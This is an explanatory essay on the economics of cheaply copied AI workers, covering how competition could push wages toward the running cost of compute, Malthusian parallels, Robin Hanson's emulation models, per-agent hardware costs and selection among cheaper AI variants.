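# Cheap copying of AI workers: subsistence wages and selection among AI systems

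## What is the claim, and what does subsistence mean for an AI?

An AI system costs a great deal to train and very little to copy. Once a company has trained a model, it can run another copy on any suitable machine, and the new copy has all the skills of the first. Since the 1990s economists and philosophers have asked what would happen to pay if systems like this could do people's jobs. One answer is that such workers would multiply until an hour of work earned little more than the cost of keeping one of them running for that hour. The economist Robin Hanson worked this out for software copies of human brains in *If Uploads Come First* (1994). A related question is which AI systems would multiply, and what the resulting population would be like.

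A copy is one running session of a trained model, and many copies of the same model can run at once. A variant is a version of an AI system that differs from others in its weights (the numbers that training adjusts), its instructions or its tools. Copies run on compute (computer hardware capacity), which firms usually rent by the hour. The running cost of a copy is the hourly cost of its hardware rental, power and upkeep.

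The claim has an economic half and an evolutionary half. The economic half starts from the running cost. As long as an hour of a copy's work sells for more than that, somebody can make money by starting another copy. Each new copy adds to the supply of labour and pushes the price of work down a little, and nobody has a reason to stop until the price has reached the running cost. The evolutionary half starts from the fact that variants differ. Some cost less to run or do better work, operators copy those more often, and after a while they make up most of the population, whatever else they happen to be like. (Whether this deserves the name of natural selection depends on further conditions, such as how closely a new variant resembles the one it came from.)

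One can accept the claim about selection without accepting the claim about subsistence wages. For example, a government could keep the price of AI work up by licensing every copy, but the licence holders would still have a strong incentive to run the cheapest variant.

### How competition sets a wage

A firm gains by hiring one more worker whenever the extra output, called the marginal product of labour, sells for more than the wage. If many firms compete for equally skilled workers, they bid the wage up to the value of the marginal product, so every worker is paid what the last one hired adds, including those doing the work the firm needs most.

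Matthew Barnett, writing for the research group Epoch AI, expresses this with the formula economists most often use. Output is Y = A × L^a × K^b, where L is labour, K is capital such as factories and roads, A is the level of technology, and a and b are numbers between 0 and 1. The wage is the rate at which output rises with labour, or a × A × L^(a−1) × K^b. Since a is less than 1, the exponent on L is negative, so adding workers lowers the wage if technology and capital stay the same. If a is 0.5, quadrupling the number of workers halves the wage. Better technology or more capital raises it.

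So the wage falls only if labour grows faster than the other inputs to production. When a and b add up to 1 and capital grows in step with labour, the wage stays the same. A lasting fall requires a fixed factor, which is an input such as land that investment cannot increase, or at least an input that grows more slowly than the number of copies. Barnett suggests ordinary infrastructure as the slow-growing input in the short run, because doubling the American railway network would be a monumental job, while the world's supply of compute doubles every few years.

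Whether copies count as more labour depends on whether they substitute for the people already working or complement them. A substitute does a worker's job in their place, while a complement makes the worker's output more valuable. A dockside crane does both, since it raises the value of its driver's hour and replaces the porters. *Superintelligence 17*, an online reading group's summary of part of the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, says that machines have long been complements on balance and have raised wages. It expects them to become substitutes at some point, after which human labour would earn about what the substitute costs. The same page includes a dissent from the economist Tyler Cowen, who thinks smart machines will always be complements, though the people they complement will change. His example is a doctor whose real work is closer to that of a friend or a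 coach, which wealthy clients will keep paying for. This is a reason to doubt that copies would replace people in every job, but it is weaker for jobs where the buyer does not care who did the work.

The claim also depends on how easily AI can substitute for human workers, and moderate substitutability is not enough. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, which describes how readily firms switch from one input to another when relative prices change. In the model of *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026), more AI lowers the labour share, the part of national income that goes to human work, only if this elasticity is above 1. At the paper's baseline value of 2, more AI still raises the real wage, because total income grows faster than the labour share falls. The subsistence argument assumes that a copy and a person are interchangeable, which means the elasticity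 is infinite.

### Malthus's model

Thomas Malthus, an English clergyman and economist, argued in *An Essay on the Principle of Population* (1798) that population growth can undo a rise in pay. If farmers find a way to grow more food, people live better for a while and the population grows. But the amount of land stays the same, so each additional worker adds less to the harvest than the one before, and wages fall back until they support a family and no more. The result is a larger population at the old standard of living. An economy in this condition is in a Malthusian state, and the nineteenth-century socialist Ferdinand Lassalle called this tendency the iron law of wages.

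The Malthusian model describes the world before the Industrial Revolution fairly well. Ashraf and Galor's *Dynamics and Stagnation in the Malthusian Epoch* (2011) compared preindustrial societies and found that those with better technology and more productive land had denser populations but were not significantly richer. England has records long enough to trace the mechanism over time. Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson's *When Did Growth Begin?* (2025) estimated English productivity from 1250 to 1870 and found no growth before 1600. Real wages changed largely because the population rose and fell with plague. After 1600 productivity grew by about 2 per cent a decade, slowly enough for population growth to offset the gains in income per person.

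But the iron law of wages was weaker than its name suggests. Bouscasse and colleagues found that population had a weak enough effect on English wages that, even before industrialization, wages could differ from their Malthusian level for long periods. Later, innovation outpaced population growth, land became less important in production, and wages rose well above subsistence.

Copies differ from human workers in how fast their numbers can grow and in who decides whether to add more. A human generation takes decades, whereas a copy is ready to work as soon as there is a machine to run it on. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy* points out that chipmakers can double the number of AI chips in a year, which nobody can do with the human population. Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, estimates that total capacity has grown by a factor of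 about 3.3 a year since 2022. If that continued, the long respites from subsistence wages in English history would be hard to repeat, unless technology or capital sped up as well. Parents decide how many children to have, and they may respond to higher pay by having fewer, as they have in rich countries. A firm that can earn four dollars an hour from a copy that costs two has no similar reason to stop adding copies.

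### Why the floor is lower for an AI

A subsistence wage is the lowest pay that keeps a worker going. For a person, that means enough for food and shelter, and in the long run enough to raise children. For an AI copy, it is the cost of running it. The operator receives the pay, and the copy itself usually gets nothing. When the price of work drops below the running cost, the operator switches the copy off and stops renting the hardware.

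There are good reasons to think the cost of running an AI worker can fall far below what a person needs, though this isn't guaranteed, because a large model on scarce hardware can be expensive. A copy needs no housing or upbringing. The developer pays the high cost of training once, however many copies it runs. Energy is also cheaper as electricity than as food. A person eats roughly 2,000 kilocalories a day, or about 2.3 kilowatt-hours. At ten cents a kilowatt-hour, that much electricity costs 23 cents, and few people could feed themselves for a day on that.

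Competition depends on the cost of a given amount of work. If a copy costs two dollars an hour and does in that hour what takes a person four, it sets the price of an hour's worth of human work at 50 cents. Barnett argues that the cost per unit of work should eventually favour machines, even on hardware no more energy-efficient than a brain, because people tire, lose concentration and did not evolve for office work. Barnett adds that the lowest wage a person can live on could also rise, because staying alive would cost more if computing facilities bid for the land that now grows food.

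### A worked example

Take an economy with 100 workers, all human, where the hourly wage in dollars follows the rule

wage = 40 × (L/100)^(−0.5)

for L workers. This has the same shape as the labour demand curve that Bouscasse and colleagues use for preindustrial England. With L at 100 the wage is 40 dollars. Now let a firm offer copies that do the same work as a person, at a running cost of 2 dollars an hour. The first copy earns its operator nearly 38 dollars an hour in profit, so others follow. At 400 workers the wage is 20 dollars. At 10,000 it is 4 dollars, and a new copy still makes money. Entry stops at 40,000 workers, where L/100 is 400, its square root is 20, and 40 divided by 20 is 2.

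Suppose productivity then doubles, so the 40 in the formula becomes 80. The wage rises to 4 dollars, which makes new copies profitable again, so operators add them until there are 160,000 workers and the wage is back at 2 dollars. Malthus's farmers went through the same process more slowly.

Total output is the sum of all the workers' marginal products, and the part that does not go to labour goes to the owners of the other inputs, such as land and buildings.

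| | Workers | Hourly wage | Output per hour | Pay for all work | Left for owners of other inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People only | 100 | $40 | $8,000 | $4,000 | $4,000 |
| Copies at $2 an hour | 40,000 | $2 | $160,000 | $80,000 | $80,000 |
| Productivity doubles | 160,000 | $2 | $640,000 | $320,000 | $320,000 |

How far the wage falls depends on the height of the floor. If the only new workers were people who needed 5 dollars an hour to live, growth would stop at 6,400 workers. Copying continues past that point and pushes the wage below what those people need to survive.

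The same arithmetic leads to selection among AI systems. Suppose a second variant does identical work but costs only 1 dollar an hour to run. At a wage of 2 dollars it is profitable, so operators add copies until the wage falls to 1 dollar, with productivity unchanged. Each copy of the older variant, which costs 2 dollars an hour to run, now loses its operator 1 dollar an hour, so operators shut those copies down without anyone having to intend to eliminate the variant.

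### The price of AI labour, the human wage and human income

People often confuse three quantities when they argue about this subject. The price of AI labour is what an hour of a copy's work sells for, and the human wage is what an hour of a person's work sells for. Human income is everything people receive, including rent, dividends, government payments and gifts.

In the example, the first two are equal because a copy can do anything a person can. Where copies can't, the two can move separately. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports Epoch AI research finding that the price of a given level of AI performance has been dropping faster than the price of any earlier transformative technology. If copies cannot nurse, we can infer very little about nurses' wages from that alone.

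Human income can rise while the wage collapses. Suppose the original 100 people own the land and buildings in equal shares. Before the copies arrive, each gets 40 dollars an hour in wages and 40 as an owner. Afterwards each gets 2 dollars in wages and 800 as an owner, ten times as much in all. If one person owns everything instead, the other 99 fall from 40 dollars to 2, and the owner collects 80,000. The wage and total output are the same in both cases. Hanson expected total wealth to rise as wages fell, and Barnett says explicitly that a wage below subsistence would not by itself mean that people starve. Both points are right as far as they go, but how most people fare depends heavily on who owns what.

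### What the example assumes

The first assumption is that AI copies are perfect substitutes for people. If every 50 copies instead need one human supervisor, and all 100 people take that job, only 5,000 copies can work. By the formula, an hour of a copy's work is then worth about 5.66 dollars. Operators still pay only 2 dollars an hour to run each copy, so they compete for supervisors and bid their pay up to about 183 dollars an hour. That is more than four times people's original wage of 40 dollars, compared with the 2 dollars they would earn under perfect substitution.

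The second assumption is free entry, meaning anyone who sees a profit can start more copies. A firm with exclusive control of the model would do better to stop at about 10,000 copies, where the wage is 4 dollars an hour and the firm keeps 2 dollars of it. People competing with those copies would also earn 4 dollars an hour, which is still a tenth of what they earned before.

The third is that hardware costs the same however much of it operators want. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (2026) drops this assumption and lets the price of compute rise with the quantity in use. Suppose the cost of a copy in the example is still 2 dollars at 40,000 copies but rises with the square root of their number. When productivity doubles, the population now stops at 80,000 and the wage settles at about 2.83 dollars. The wage still equals the running cost, but that cost has risen, and part of the gain goes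 to hardware suppliers.

Recent work leaves open whether supply in the real market will exceed demand or fall short of it. Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, estimate that two years' output of chips could supply as many working hours as 140 million to 700 million full-time employees, using the most capable models, and say there could be a glut if demand lags. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming* describes a shortage, in which access to the strongest models becomes more expensive and everyday users move to smaller ones. A person doing the same work as those models would be better off in the shortage, since the cost of a copy caps that person's pay.

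## How many copies of an AI can be run, and what does each one cost?

In the worked example, a copy cost 2 dollars an hour and operators could start as many as they liked. In practice, copies share a limited stock of chips, and each copy's cost depends on how many share a machine and how fast they have to work.

### Why copying is cheap and running is not

A trained model is a file of weights. Kimi K2.6, a Chinese open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download), has a trillion of them, which take up about 500 gigabytes. Copying the file costs almost nothing, but to run the model, an operator has to load the weights into the fast memory attached to AI chips. The chips then read the weights again for every token (a word or piece of a word) that the model writes.

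Epoch AI works through the arithmetic for a rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips. The rack can read all 500 gigabytes in a little under a thousandth of a second, so a 1,000-token answer takes about 0.87 seconds. But one pass through the weights can serve many sessions at once, which engineers call batching. A hundred sessions with 8,000-token prompts can each get their 1,000 tokens in about 0.92 seconds, so the rack does a hundred times the work in 6 per cent more time. Its total output keeps rising until about 870 sessions share it. After that the chips are calculating as fast as they can, each further session slows the others, and eventually the operator needs another rack. (These are ideal figures. When Epoch fitted its model to 111 real test runs, its estimate of the rack's output fell from about 640,000 tokens a second to 400,000.)

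Each session also needs its own memory to store the text it has handled so far. This takes 280 megabytes at 8,000 tokens, so about 4.5 gigabytes at 128,000, and the chips also have to read all of it for every new token. This makes long jobs far more expensive than short ones. Epoch estimates that all the newest Nvidia chips at the end of 2025 could together produce 20 billion tokens a second for short prompts, but only 500 million for prompts of 128,000 tokens. The second figure is more relevant to AI workers, since coding agents routinely handle more than 100,000 tokens at a time, according to the testing firm Artificial Analysis.

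The developer pays for training only once, so the training cost per copy falls as it runs more copies. Suppose training costs a billion dollars and the model stays in use for a year. Training would add about 114,000 dollars to the cost of each hour of work if the developer ran one copy, but 11 cents if it ran a million. Epoch AI points out that running costs don't spread out in this way, because they come with every use. Once a developer has paid for training, it gains from any sale above the running cost, so the training cost doesn't set a minimum price for an hour's work. But a firm that expected never to recover that cost wouldn't train the next model.

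### From memory chips to workers

Li and Bye estimate that two years' output of chips could supply the working hours of hundreds of millions of people. They based the estimate on the supply of the fast memory that AI processors use, because a shortage of it limits how many processors chipmakers can make. They took projected memory shipments from 2025 through 2027 and calculated how many processors these could equip, counted as equivalents of Nvidia's GB300. They then multiplied by the number of agents, or continuously running copies, that one GB300 can run at once.

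Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* summarizes a full report by Jason Li, which estimates that 33 million to 171 million agents can run at once on frontier models, the most capable ones available. The estimate for DeepSeek V4 Pro, an efficient open-weight model, is about 1.9 billion. Wccftech reports a test in which one GB300 ran 57.5 agents on that model. If Li used a similar figure, the estimates are based on about 33 million GB300-equivalents, each running one to five frontier agents.

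The last step converts the number of copies into an equivalent number of human workers. A week has 168 hours and a full-time employee works about 40 of them, so a copy that runs nonstop works as many hours as 4.2 employees.

| Model | Copies running at once | Hours a week | Equivalent full-time workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier, low estimate | 33 million | 5.5 billion | 139 million |
| Frontier, high estimate | 171 million | 28.7 billion | 718 million |
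| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1.9 billion | 319 billion | 8 billion |

These figures are for capacity, and the number of copies at work will be lower. Companies also use chips to train models and run experiments, and slow construction of data centres could leave some chips unused. When Li and Bye estimate revenue, they assume only 20 per cent of the compute is used for paid work. A fifth of the frontier range is 28 million to 144 million full-time workers, which is still comparable to the roughly 100 million knowledge workers in the United States.

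The estimate also measures only the hours of work, not its quality. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that in November 2026 none of the six models Epoch tried on its own staff's tasks met its standard for an employee. A year earlier, Epoch had estimated that OpenAI alone could run tens of millions of digital workers, but only on a narrow set of tasks.

An operator can run fewer copies of an AI to make each one faster. vLLM (2026), a page from the developers of widely used software for running models, explains that cost efficiency determines how many agents fit on a given hardware budget, and latency determines how quickly each one gets through its work. The test behind the 57.5 figure therefore sets minimum speeds, which range from 20 to 180 tokens a second according to Forkast. A chip can run more agents at the slower speeds. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* (2025) predicted that by the end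 of 2027 a leading company could use 6 per cent of its compute to run about a million copies at 50 times human thinking speed. In hours of thought that equals 50 million copies at human speed, but the faster copies would finish a long chain of reasoning much sooner.

### What an hour of work costs

Most customers pay for AI by the token, so the price of an hour depends on how much a copy writes. Epoch AI calculated in May 2026 that 300 dollars would buy about 5 million tokens of output from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, or 25 million from Kimi K2.6. These figures include the cost of input, assuming the model reads 25 tokens for each one it writes. A copy writing 35 tokens a second, about the slowest speed that Epoch thinks users will accept, produces 126,000 tokens an hour, which costs about 7.60 dollars for Opus 4.7 and 1.50 dollars for Kimi K2.6.

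Li and Bye's revenue estimate implies a slightly higher figure. They calculate that selling a fifth of the projected capacity at current prices would bring in 2.6 to 5.3 trillion dollars a year. A fifth of the largest estimate is 34 million copies. If those copies run around the clock and bring in the lower revenue, each hour sells for nearly 9 dollars.

The hardware itself can cost much less than these prices. Epoch AI's data on chip sales put Nvidia's H100 at $25,000 and 700 watts. Over four years of constant use, the chip costs 71 cents an hour, and its electricity adds 7 cents at ten cents a kilowatt-hour. The closely related H200 ran 1.4 DeepSeek agents in the test that Wccftech reports, so at the H100's hourly cost, each agent costs about 56 cents an hour. Even if a GB300 costs three times as much to own and run, each of its 57.5 agents costs about 4 cents an hour.

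Electricity accounts for almost none of this cost. Forkast reports that a megawatt supports 91,507 agents at the slowest speed in the test, or 11 watts and about a tenth of a cent an hour for each agent. A human brain uses about 20 watts. But according to Artificial Analysis' *AA-AgentPerf Methodology*, the test measures only the power that the processors and their memory draw, so cooling and the rest of the building would add to the total.

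Running a copy of an open-weight model probably costs between 4 cents and 1.50 dollars an hour. The low figure assumes that every chip is fully used day and night, and it leaves out buildings, networking and staff. The high figure includes any profit the seller makes. Epoch guesses that Kimi K2.6 sells for close to what it costs to serve, and that OpenAI keeps about half of what it charges for its GPT models. If so, most of the gap between the low and high figures for open models comes from the difference between benchmark conditions and those in a working data centre, and operators could close part of it by keeping their chips busier.

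### Why scarce chips keep the price up

In the worked example, entry stopped at 40,000 workers, where the wage had fallen to the 2 dollars an hour that a copy costs to run. Suppose there are only enough chips to bring the total to 10,000 workers. An hour of work then sells for 4 dollars. Operators bid against each other until they pay 4 dollars an hour to rent hardware that costs 2 dollars an hour to make and power. Operators who rent make no profit at that price, so to them the wage seems to have fallen to the running cost. The other 2 dollars go to whoever owns or makes the chips.

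Something like this is already happening. Most spending on AI hardware goes to Nvidia, whose chips, as Epoch AI notes, carry a relatively high profit margin and so deliver less computing per dollar than some of Google's. Part of what an operator counts as running cost is therefore Nvidia's profit, and it could shrink if other chipmakers caught up. (The same dependence on a few suppliers makes chips an obvious place to regulate copying.)

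How long the shortage lasts depends on whether demand keeps growing faster than supply. In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the world's capacity to run a model of fixed size was growing about 3.4-fold a year, while demand for tokens was growing about tenfold. The supply figure comes from chip sales and specifications. The demand figure is less certain because it comes from the number of tokens that Google and other providers process, and nobody outside the companies knows how many of those come from small models answering easy questions.

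Epoch also estimated demand by extrapolating from heavy users. Apple reportedly lets some of its engineers spend up to 300 dollars a day on tokens, and Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in a month. If every software engineer who uses AI daily used it as heavily as these employees, together they would need between 200 million and 4 billion tokens a second. The newest chips could supply that many tokens for short prompts but would struggle with the long prompts that agents use.

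More recent figures suggest that supply is growing faster than this for the kind of work agents do. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in November 2026 that the capacity to run agents grew 4.6 times in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6 times. The first figure accounts for memory and the links between chips as well as calculating speed. On the demand side, Epoch found that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at market prices, had recently been doubling about every month, though no company could keep that up for long.

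In *AI Agents Forecast to Boost Tech Cash Flow as Usage Soars* (2026), Goldman Sachs forecast that chips would be short for another 12 to 18 months from May 2026, and that token use would rise 24-fold by 2030, which is only about 2.2-fold a year counted from 2026. If supply kept growing 3.4-fold a year, it would overtake demand well before 2030, and the part of the price that comes from scarcity would disappear. If demand instead grew at Epoch's rate of 10-fold a year, chip owners would keep collecting that part of the price. But a growing shortage is hard to sustain for many years, because higher prices give manufacturers a reason to build more factories.

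### The falling price of the same performance

Even during a shortage, each unit of work can get cheaper, because developers keep finding ways to get the same result with less computing. Luke Emberson and David Roodman, in a September 2026 report for Epoch AI, tracked the cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks covering mathematics, science and games of skill. That cost has fallen by about 47 per cent a quarter since 2023, or a factor of 13 a year. If that continued, work that needs a $7.60 hour of computing today would cost 58 cents in a year.

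Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, found a slower decline, by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. They used prices from April 2024 to November 2025 to calculate the cost of running a whole benchmark, multiplying each model's price per token by the number of tokens it used. Counting tokens matters because newer models often cost less per token but reason at greater length before they answer. Earlier estimates based on token prices alone were as high as a factor of 1,000 a year. The rate also varied a lot with difficulty. On a test of graduate-level science questions, the price of a top score fell by a factor of 31 a year, while the price of a low score fell by a factor of only 1.7.

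Gundlach and colleagues estimate that better algorithms cut AI prices by about a factor of 3 a year, and that better hardware accounts for some of the rest of the fall. Both figures are uncertain. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) puts the algorithmic factor at 3.22, with a 90 per cent confidence interval from 1.54 to 6.75, and the hardware factor at about 1.3. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* gives a higher hardware figure, 1.49, based on what the average dollar spent on chips has bought since 2023. Gundlach and colleagues attribute the remainder to competition, which has forced sellers to accept thinner margins. Margins can't keep shrinking indefinitely, because once the price has fallen to the cost of running the AI, it can fall further only if that cost does.

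The best available AI, by contrast, has become more expensive to run. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running a frontier model through a benchmark rose 3 to 18 times each year, because the models were bigger and did more reasoning. The effect on pay therefore depends on the job. If a job needs a fixed level of skill, such as checking invoices, the cost of a copy that can do it falls every year, and the wage cap falls too. If customers always want the best work they can get, as they might from a lawyer in a large dispute, the wage cap depends on the price of the newest model, which may not fall.

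### Do a million copies do the work of a million people?

A million copies of an AI can answer a million separate customer calls, but they may help much less with a single problem, because some steps have to wait for others. If a tenth of a project has to happen in sequence, no number of copies working at the same speed can finish it more than ten times faster than one copy.

The economist Phil Trammell makes a broader version of this argument about research in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026). Doubling every input to a factory at least doubles its output, because the owner can build a second, identical factory. This isn't guaranteed in research, where a second team that makes the same discovery as the first adds almost nothing. Most economic models of automated research nevertheless assume that doubling the number of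 researchers speeds up progress by the same proportion, however many there are already.

Trammell adds that research effort is useful only up to a limit, which is the amount that existing tools and methods can divide up, coordinate and put back together. Trammell's example is a factory that makes robots. No number of today's engineers could double the factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find improvements, install them and test them, probably several times over. An accurate simulator of the production line would raise the limit by letting them test many changes at once.

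AI research has the same problem, because an experiment consists partly of calculations that depend on earlier ones. More chips allow more experiments to run at once but do not make any of them shorter. Dividing the work also requires coordination. *The Economic Impacts of Generative AI on the Structure of Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2025) models this for human workers, where a firm that gives each person a narrower job saves on wages but has more people to coordinate.

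Copies of an AI can start with the same knowledge, without years of schooling, and can share code and results, so Trammell expects a large one-time gain when they replace human researchers. But copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. Trammell suggests that Einstein and Niels Bohr together may have advanced quantum physics faster than a hundred copies of Einstein would have. Developers may eventually build teams of AIs that are more varied than any human team, though today's AI teams are much less varied.

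The rate of progress then depends on how fast the tools for dividing work improve. If they keep pace with the number of AI researchers, progress accelerates as the standard models predict. If they improve more slowly, progress still accelerates, but less. If they improve slowly enough, technology grows at a steady rate that is faster than before. Hardly anyone has measured this, so nobody knows which case is right. Trammell proposes giving increasingly large groups of agents the same problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, for a fixed time, and seeing at what group size extra agents mostly repeat each other's work.

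Limits of this kind would reduce the number of copies worth running, but they wouldn't stop wages from falling. If copies duplicate each other's work, it takes fewer of them to reach the point where the last one added earns only its running cost. A human researcher who could do only what the copies do would earn no more than a copy costs to run. One who thinks differently might earn much more, because a team of near-identical copies gains more from a different kind of thinker than from another copy.

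## Why did Robin Hanson expect wages to fall to the cost of hardware?

In 1994, after nine years in AI research, Robin Hanson thought intelligence might be so hard to design that engineers would copy it from people before they could build it from scratch. They would scan a brain, model how its cells behave and run the whole model on a computer. This emulation, or em (an upload in the early texts), would act like the person it came from even if its makers had little idea how it thought. Nobody has made an em, and trained AI models came first, but most of his economic argument requires only a capable worker that can be copied.

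### One contract lawyer

Hanson's 1994 example is an em who works as a contract lawyer and doesn't care whether there are more of her. Somebody offers to pay for a copy, which would have to start without the original's possessions, spouse or job. The lawyer agrees if she thinks the copy would still find life worth living on what it could earn. She might agree even if the copy had to borrow the price of its hardware and repay the loan out of its wages. So there is a minimum income at which she will accept copying, and while contract lawyers earn more than that, another copy is worth making.

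Even if most ems refused such an offer, the ones who accepted could fill every opening. Hanson concludes that pay for contract lawyers would quickly fall close to the lowest wage that any capable em lawyer would take, unless the willing ems were few enough to agree to hold out for more. The number of contract lawyers would rise, many of the old ones would lose their jobs, and a large fraction of the new ones would be copies of one person. The same would happen more slowly in a trade that no em had learned, because the first copies would also have to borrow money for their training.

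Human populations can also grow in response to higher pay, but Hanson expected the economy to grow faster than people can have babies, so income per person would keep rising. The em population, by contrast, could grow as fast as factories build computers to run it. Its growth might stop early if no capable em thought a copy's life worth living at the going wage. Hanson expected this reluctance to fade over time, because the ems most willing to be copied at low pay would soon outnumber the rest. The population would then keep growing until ems were so poor that a further cut in income would make them too unproductive to cover even their reduced costs.

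Total wealth would rise throughout. A person who owned a bit of everything, including shares in firms that lend to ems, would gain more as an owner than they lost as a worker. Hanson advised readers to buy mutual funds and real estate, and to look for ways to sell part of their future wages.

### Why machines raise wages before they lower them

The lawyer's story doesn't explain why machines have mostly raised wages so far. Hanson, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, later built a model in which they first raise wages and then lower them. It uses the output formula given earlier, with ordinary computers, M, as an extra input:

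Y = A × L^α × K^β × M^γ

where A is technology and L is labour, as before, and K is all other capital, including education. Labour is a sum, L = H + U, in which H is human labour and U is the labour of machines intelligent enough to do a person's job. An ordinary computer in M makes everyone's labour more productive, while a machine in U simply adds to the supply of labour. The exponents add up to less than 1, so doubling every input less than doubles output.

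Investors build a machine only if it earns at least its yearly cost, which is the cost of building it multiplied by the sum of the interest rate and the rate at which computer prices are falling. The second rate matters because an investor who waits a year can buy the same machine for less. As long as a machine that can do a person's job costs more per year than the person, nobody builds one, and the human wage grows with output per person. When the machine's yearly cost drops below the wage, investors build more and more of these machines until the wage equals that cost. From then on, the wage falls as fast as computer prices.

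Suppose such a machine costs a million dollars today, the interest rate is 5 per cent and computer prices halve every two years. The machine must then earn about 397,000 dollars a year to cover its cost, while a person earns 50,000. In Hanson's main example, output grows by 4.3 per cent a year and the population by 1.5 per cent, so the human wage rises by about 2.8 per cent a year. After five and a half years, the wage has risen to 58,000 dollars and the machine's yearly cost has fallen to the same figure. Ten years after that, the wage is about 1,800 dollars. Interest rates would probably rise along with growth. A rise of 40 percentage points would double the machine's yearly cost and delay the fall in wages by about two years. Wages in this model rise until they begin to fall, so rising wages today are poor evidence that they will keep rising.

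The rate of economic growth also jumps. Hanson's equation for it is

growth = (a + αh + γp) / (1 − β − γ)

where a is the yearly improvement in general technology, h is human population growth and p is the yearly fall in computer prices. Hanson sets a at 1 per cent, α at 0.25, β at 0.5 and γ at 0.02. Halving every two years makes p about 35 per cent. Once machines do the work of people, the 0.25 that belonged to human labour moves over to γ, which becomes 0.27, and α becomes zero. The fall in computer prices then affects more than a quarter of production instead of a fiftieth.

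| | Before machines replace labour | After |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of output | 4.3% a year | 45% a year |
| Time for output to double | 16 years | 18 months |
| Human wage | Rises 2.8% a year | Halves every two years |
| Number of workers, human and machine | Grows 1.5% a year | Doubles about every ten months |

These growth rates are much less certain than the direction of wages. If technology improves with experience instead of at a fixed rate, lowering the human share of production from 0.25 to 0.241 shortens the doubling time from 16 years to 13 months, and at 0.24 the model has no steady growth rate at all. A result this sensitive to small changes in one parameter is a weak forecast, and Hanson kept to the fixed rate as the more conservative choice. He supported the possibility of fast growth by citing a projection from historical trends, which gave a median date of around 2025 for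 the world economy to start doubling every year or two. That date has passed, and world output still takes well over a decade to double.

Hanson also modeled a range of jobs, ordered by how much better people are at them than machines. Machines take over gradually, starting with the jobs where the human advantage is smallest. A person's wage equals the cost of a machine multiplied by the human advantage in the job at the border between human and machine work. Suppose that this advantage is three times larger at the 75th percentile of jobs than at the 25th. If computer prices halve every two years and output per person grows by 22 per cent a year, machines go from doing a quarter of the jobs to doing three quarters in four years. The price of a machine falls to a quarter of what it was, but the human advantage at the border triples, so wages fall by only a quarter. Once the advantage stops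 growing, wages fall as fast as computer prices.

The paper includes one case in which wages recover. If customers insist on humans for some services, and those services remain 5 per cent of production, human wages rise with output even after machines do the other jobs. The economy then doubles every 27 months instead of every 18.

### The wage formula

Hanson (2016), in *The Age of Em*, described a whole society of emulations. He predicted that once a thousand people had been scanned to make competing ems, and a thousand useful adjustments to their minds were available, almost all wages would be within about a factor of four of the cost of renting and powering an em's hardware. io9's *What will life be like when digital brains outnumber humans?*, an interview from the time Hanson was writing the book, gives the formula behind this:

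wage = hardware cost + (training cost ÷ number of trained copies) + inducement

The inducement is the extra pay needed to get two productive ems to compete for the same kind of job. If only one em could do the work, it could charge as much as customers would pay, so the wage falls only when a second em finds it worthwhile to compete.

Suppose hardware costs 2 dollars an hour, training costs 500,000 dollars, each copy works 10,000 hours (about five years of full-time work) and the inducement is 50 cents an hour.

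| Trained copies | Hardware | Training | Inducement | Hourly wage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $2.00 | $50.00 | $0.50 | $52.50 |
| 100 | $2.00 | $0.50 | $0.50 | $3.00 |
| 1,000,000 | $2.00 | less than $0.01 | $0.50 | $2.50 |

Human workers are all in the first row because each has to be trained separately. For widely copied ems, the training cost per copy is almost zero, so Hanson expected most of the extra pay that skilled people earn today to disappear. In a passage that Econlib quotes, he points out that firms now economize on lawyers because lawyers cost more than janitors. If the two cost about the same, firms would hire more lawyers and fewer janitors.

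On Hanson's blog, Overcoming Bias, a reader objected that wages should fall all the way to the first term. A trained em and its copies would each rather work for a cent less than be switched off, so they would undercut one another until nothing was left to pay for the training. Hanson replied that a clan, meaning all the copies of one person, would pay for training and marketing under a contract that stops its members from accepting less than it needs to recover the cost. He said clans without such contracts would go bankrupt. The reader answered that contracts have to be enforced, which would be especially hard against an em about to lose its hardware. Split among a million copies, the training cost is a tiny fraction of a cent an hour for each, so the dispute hardly affects the wage.

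### What the owner of the best template can charge

A firm that controls the best template (the em or model from which it makes copies) can charge more than the formula suggests, but how much more is limited by its lead over the next best template. In Overcoming Bias' *Boost For Being Best*, Hanson estimates this lead for ems. If human ability follows a normal distribution, the best of 10 billion people is on average about 6.4 standard deviations above the mean, but only about 0.15 above the second best. Using the spread of today's wages, he estimates that the best person at a task is four to five times as productive as the median person, but only a little over 3 per cent more productive than the runner-up. If copies of the runner-up will work for 2.50 dollars an hour, copies of the best can ask about 2.58.

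Hanson estimates that the same lead would let the best ems take about 20 extra minutes off in a ten-hour day and still keep their jobs. If the top two clans agreed not to undercut each other, the third would set the limit on their leisure, and the best clan could take 30 extra minutes and the second 10. Hanson thinks these figures are too low, partly because real abilities have more extreme outliers than a normal distribution does.

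The lead could be much larger when there are few suppliers. With five draws from the same distribution instead of 10 billion, the average gap between the best two is more than four times as wide, which is a productivity lead of roughly 17 per cent under Hanson's other assumptions. Only a few AI companies train the strongest models, so the leads between them could easily be bigger than those between Hanson's clans, although these companies aren't random draws from the human population.

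In the earlier example of 100 people competing with copies that cost 2 dollars an hour to run, a firm with the only usable model made the most profit by charging 4 dollars an hour. Suppose a rival now offers a model that costs the same to run but does 80 per cent as much work in an hour. The rival can sell the equivalent of an hour of the leader's work for 2.50 dollars, so the leader can't charge more than that. People doing the same work also earn 2.50 dollars an hour, 50 cents more than if there were two equally good models. The leading firm keeps the rent on each of its copies, which is also 50 cents an hour.

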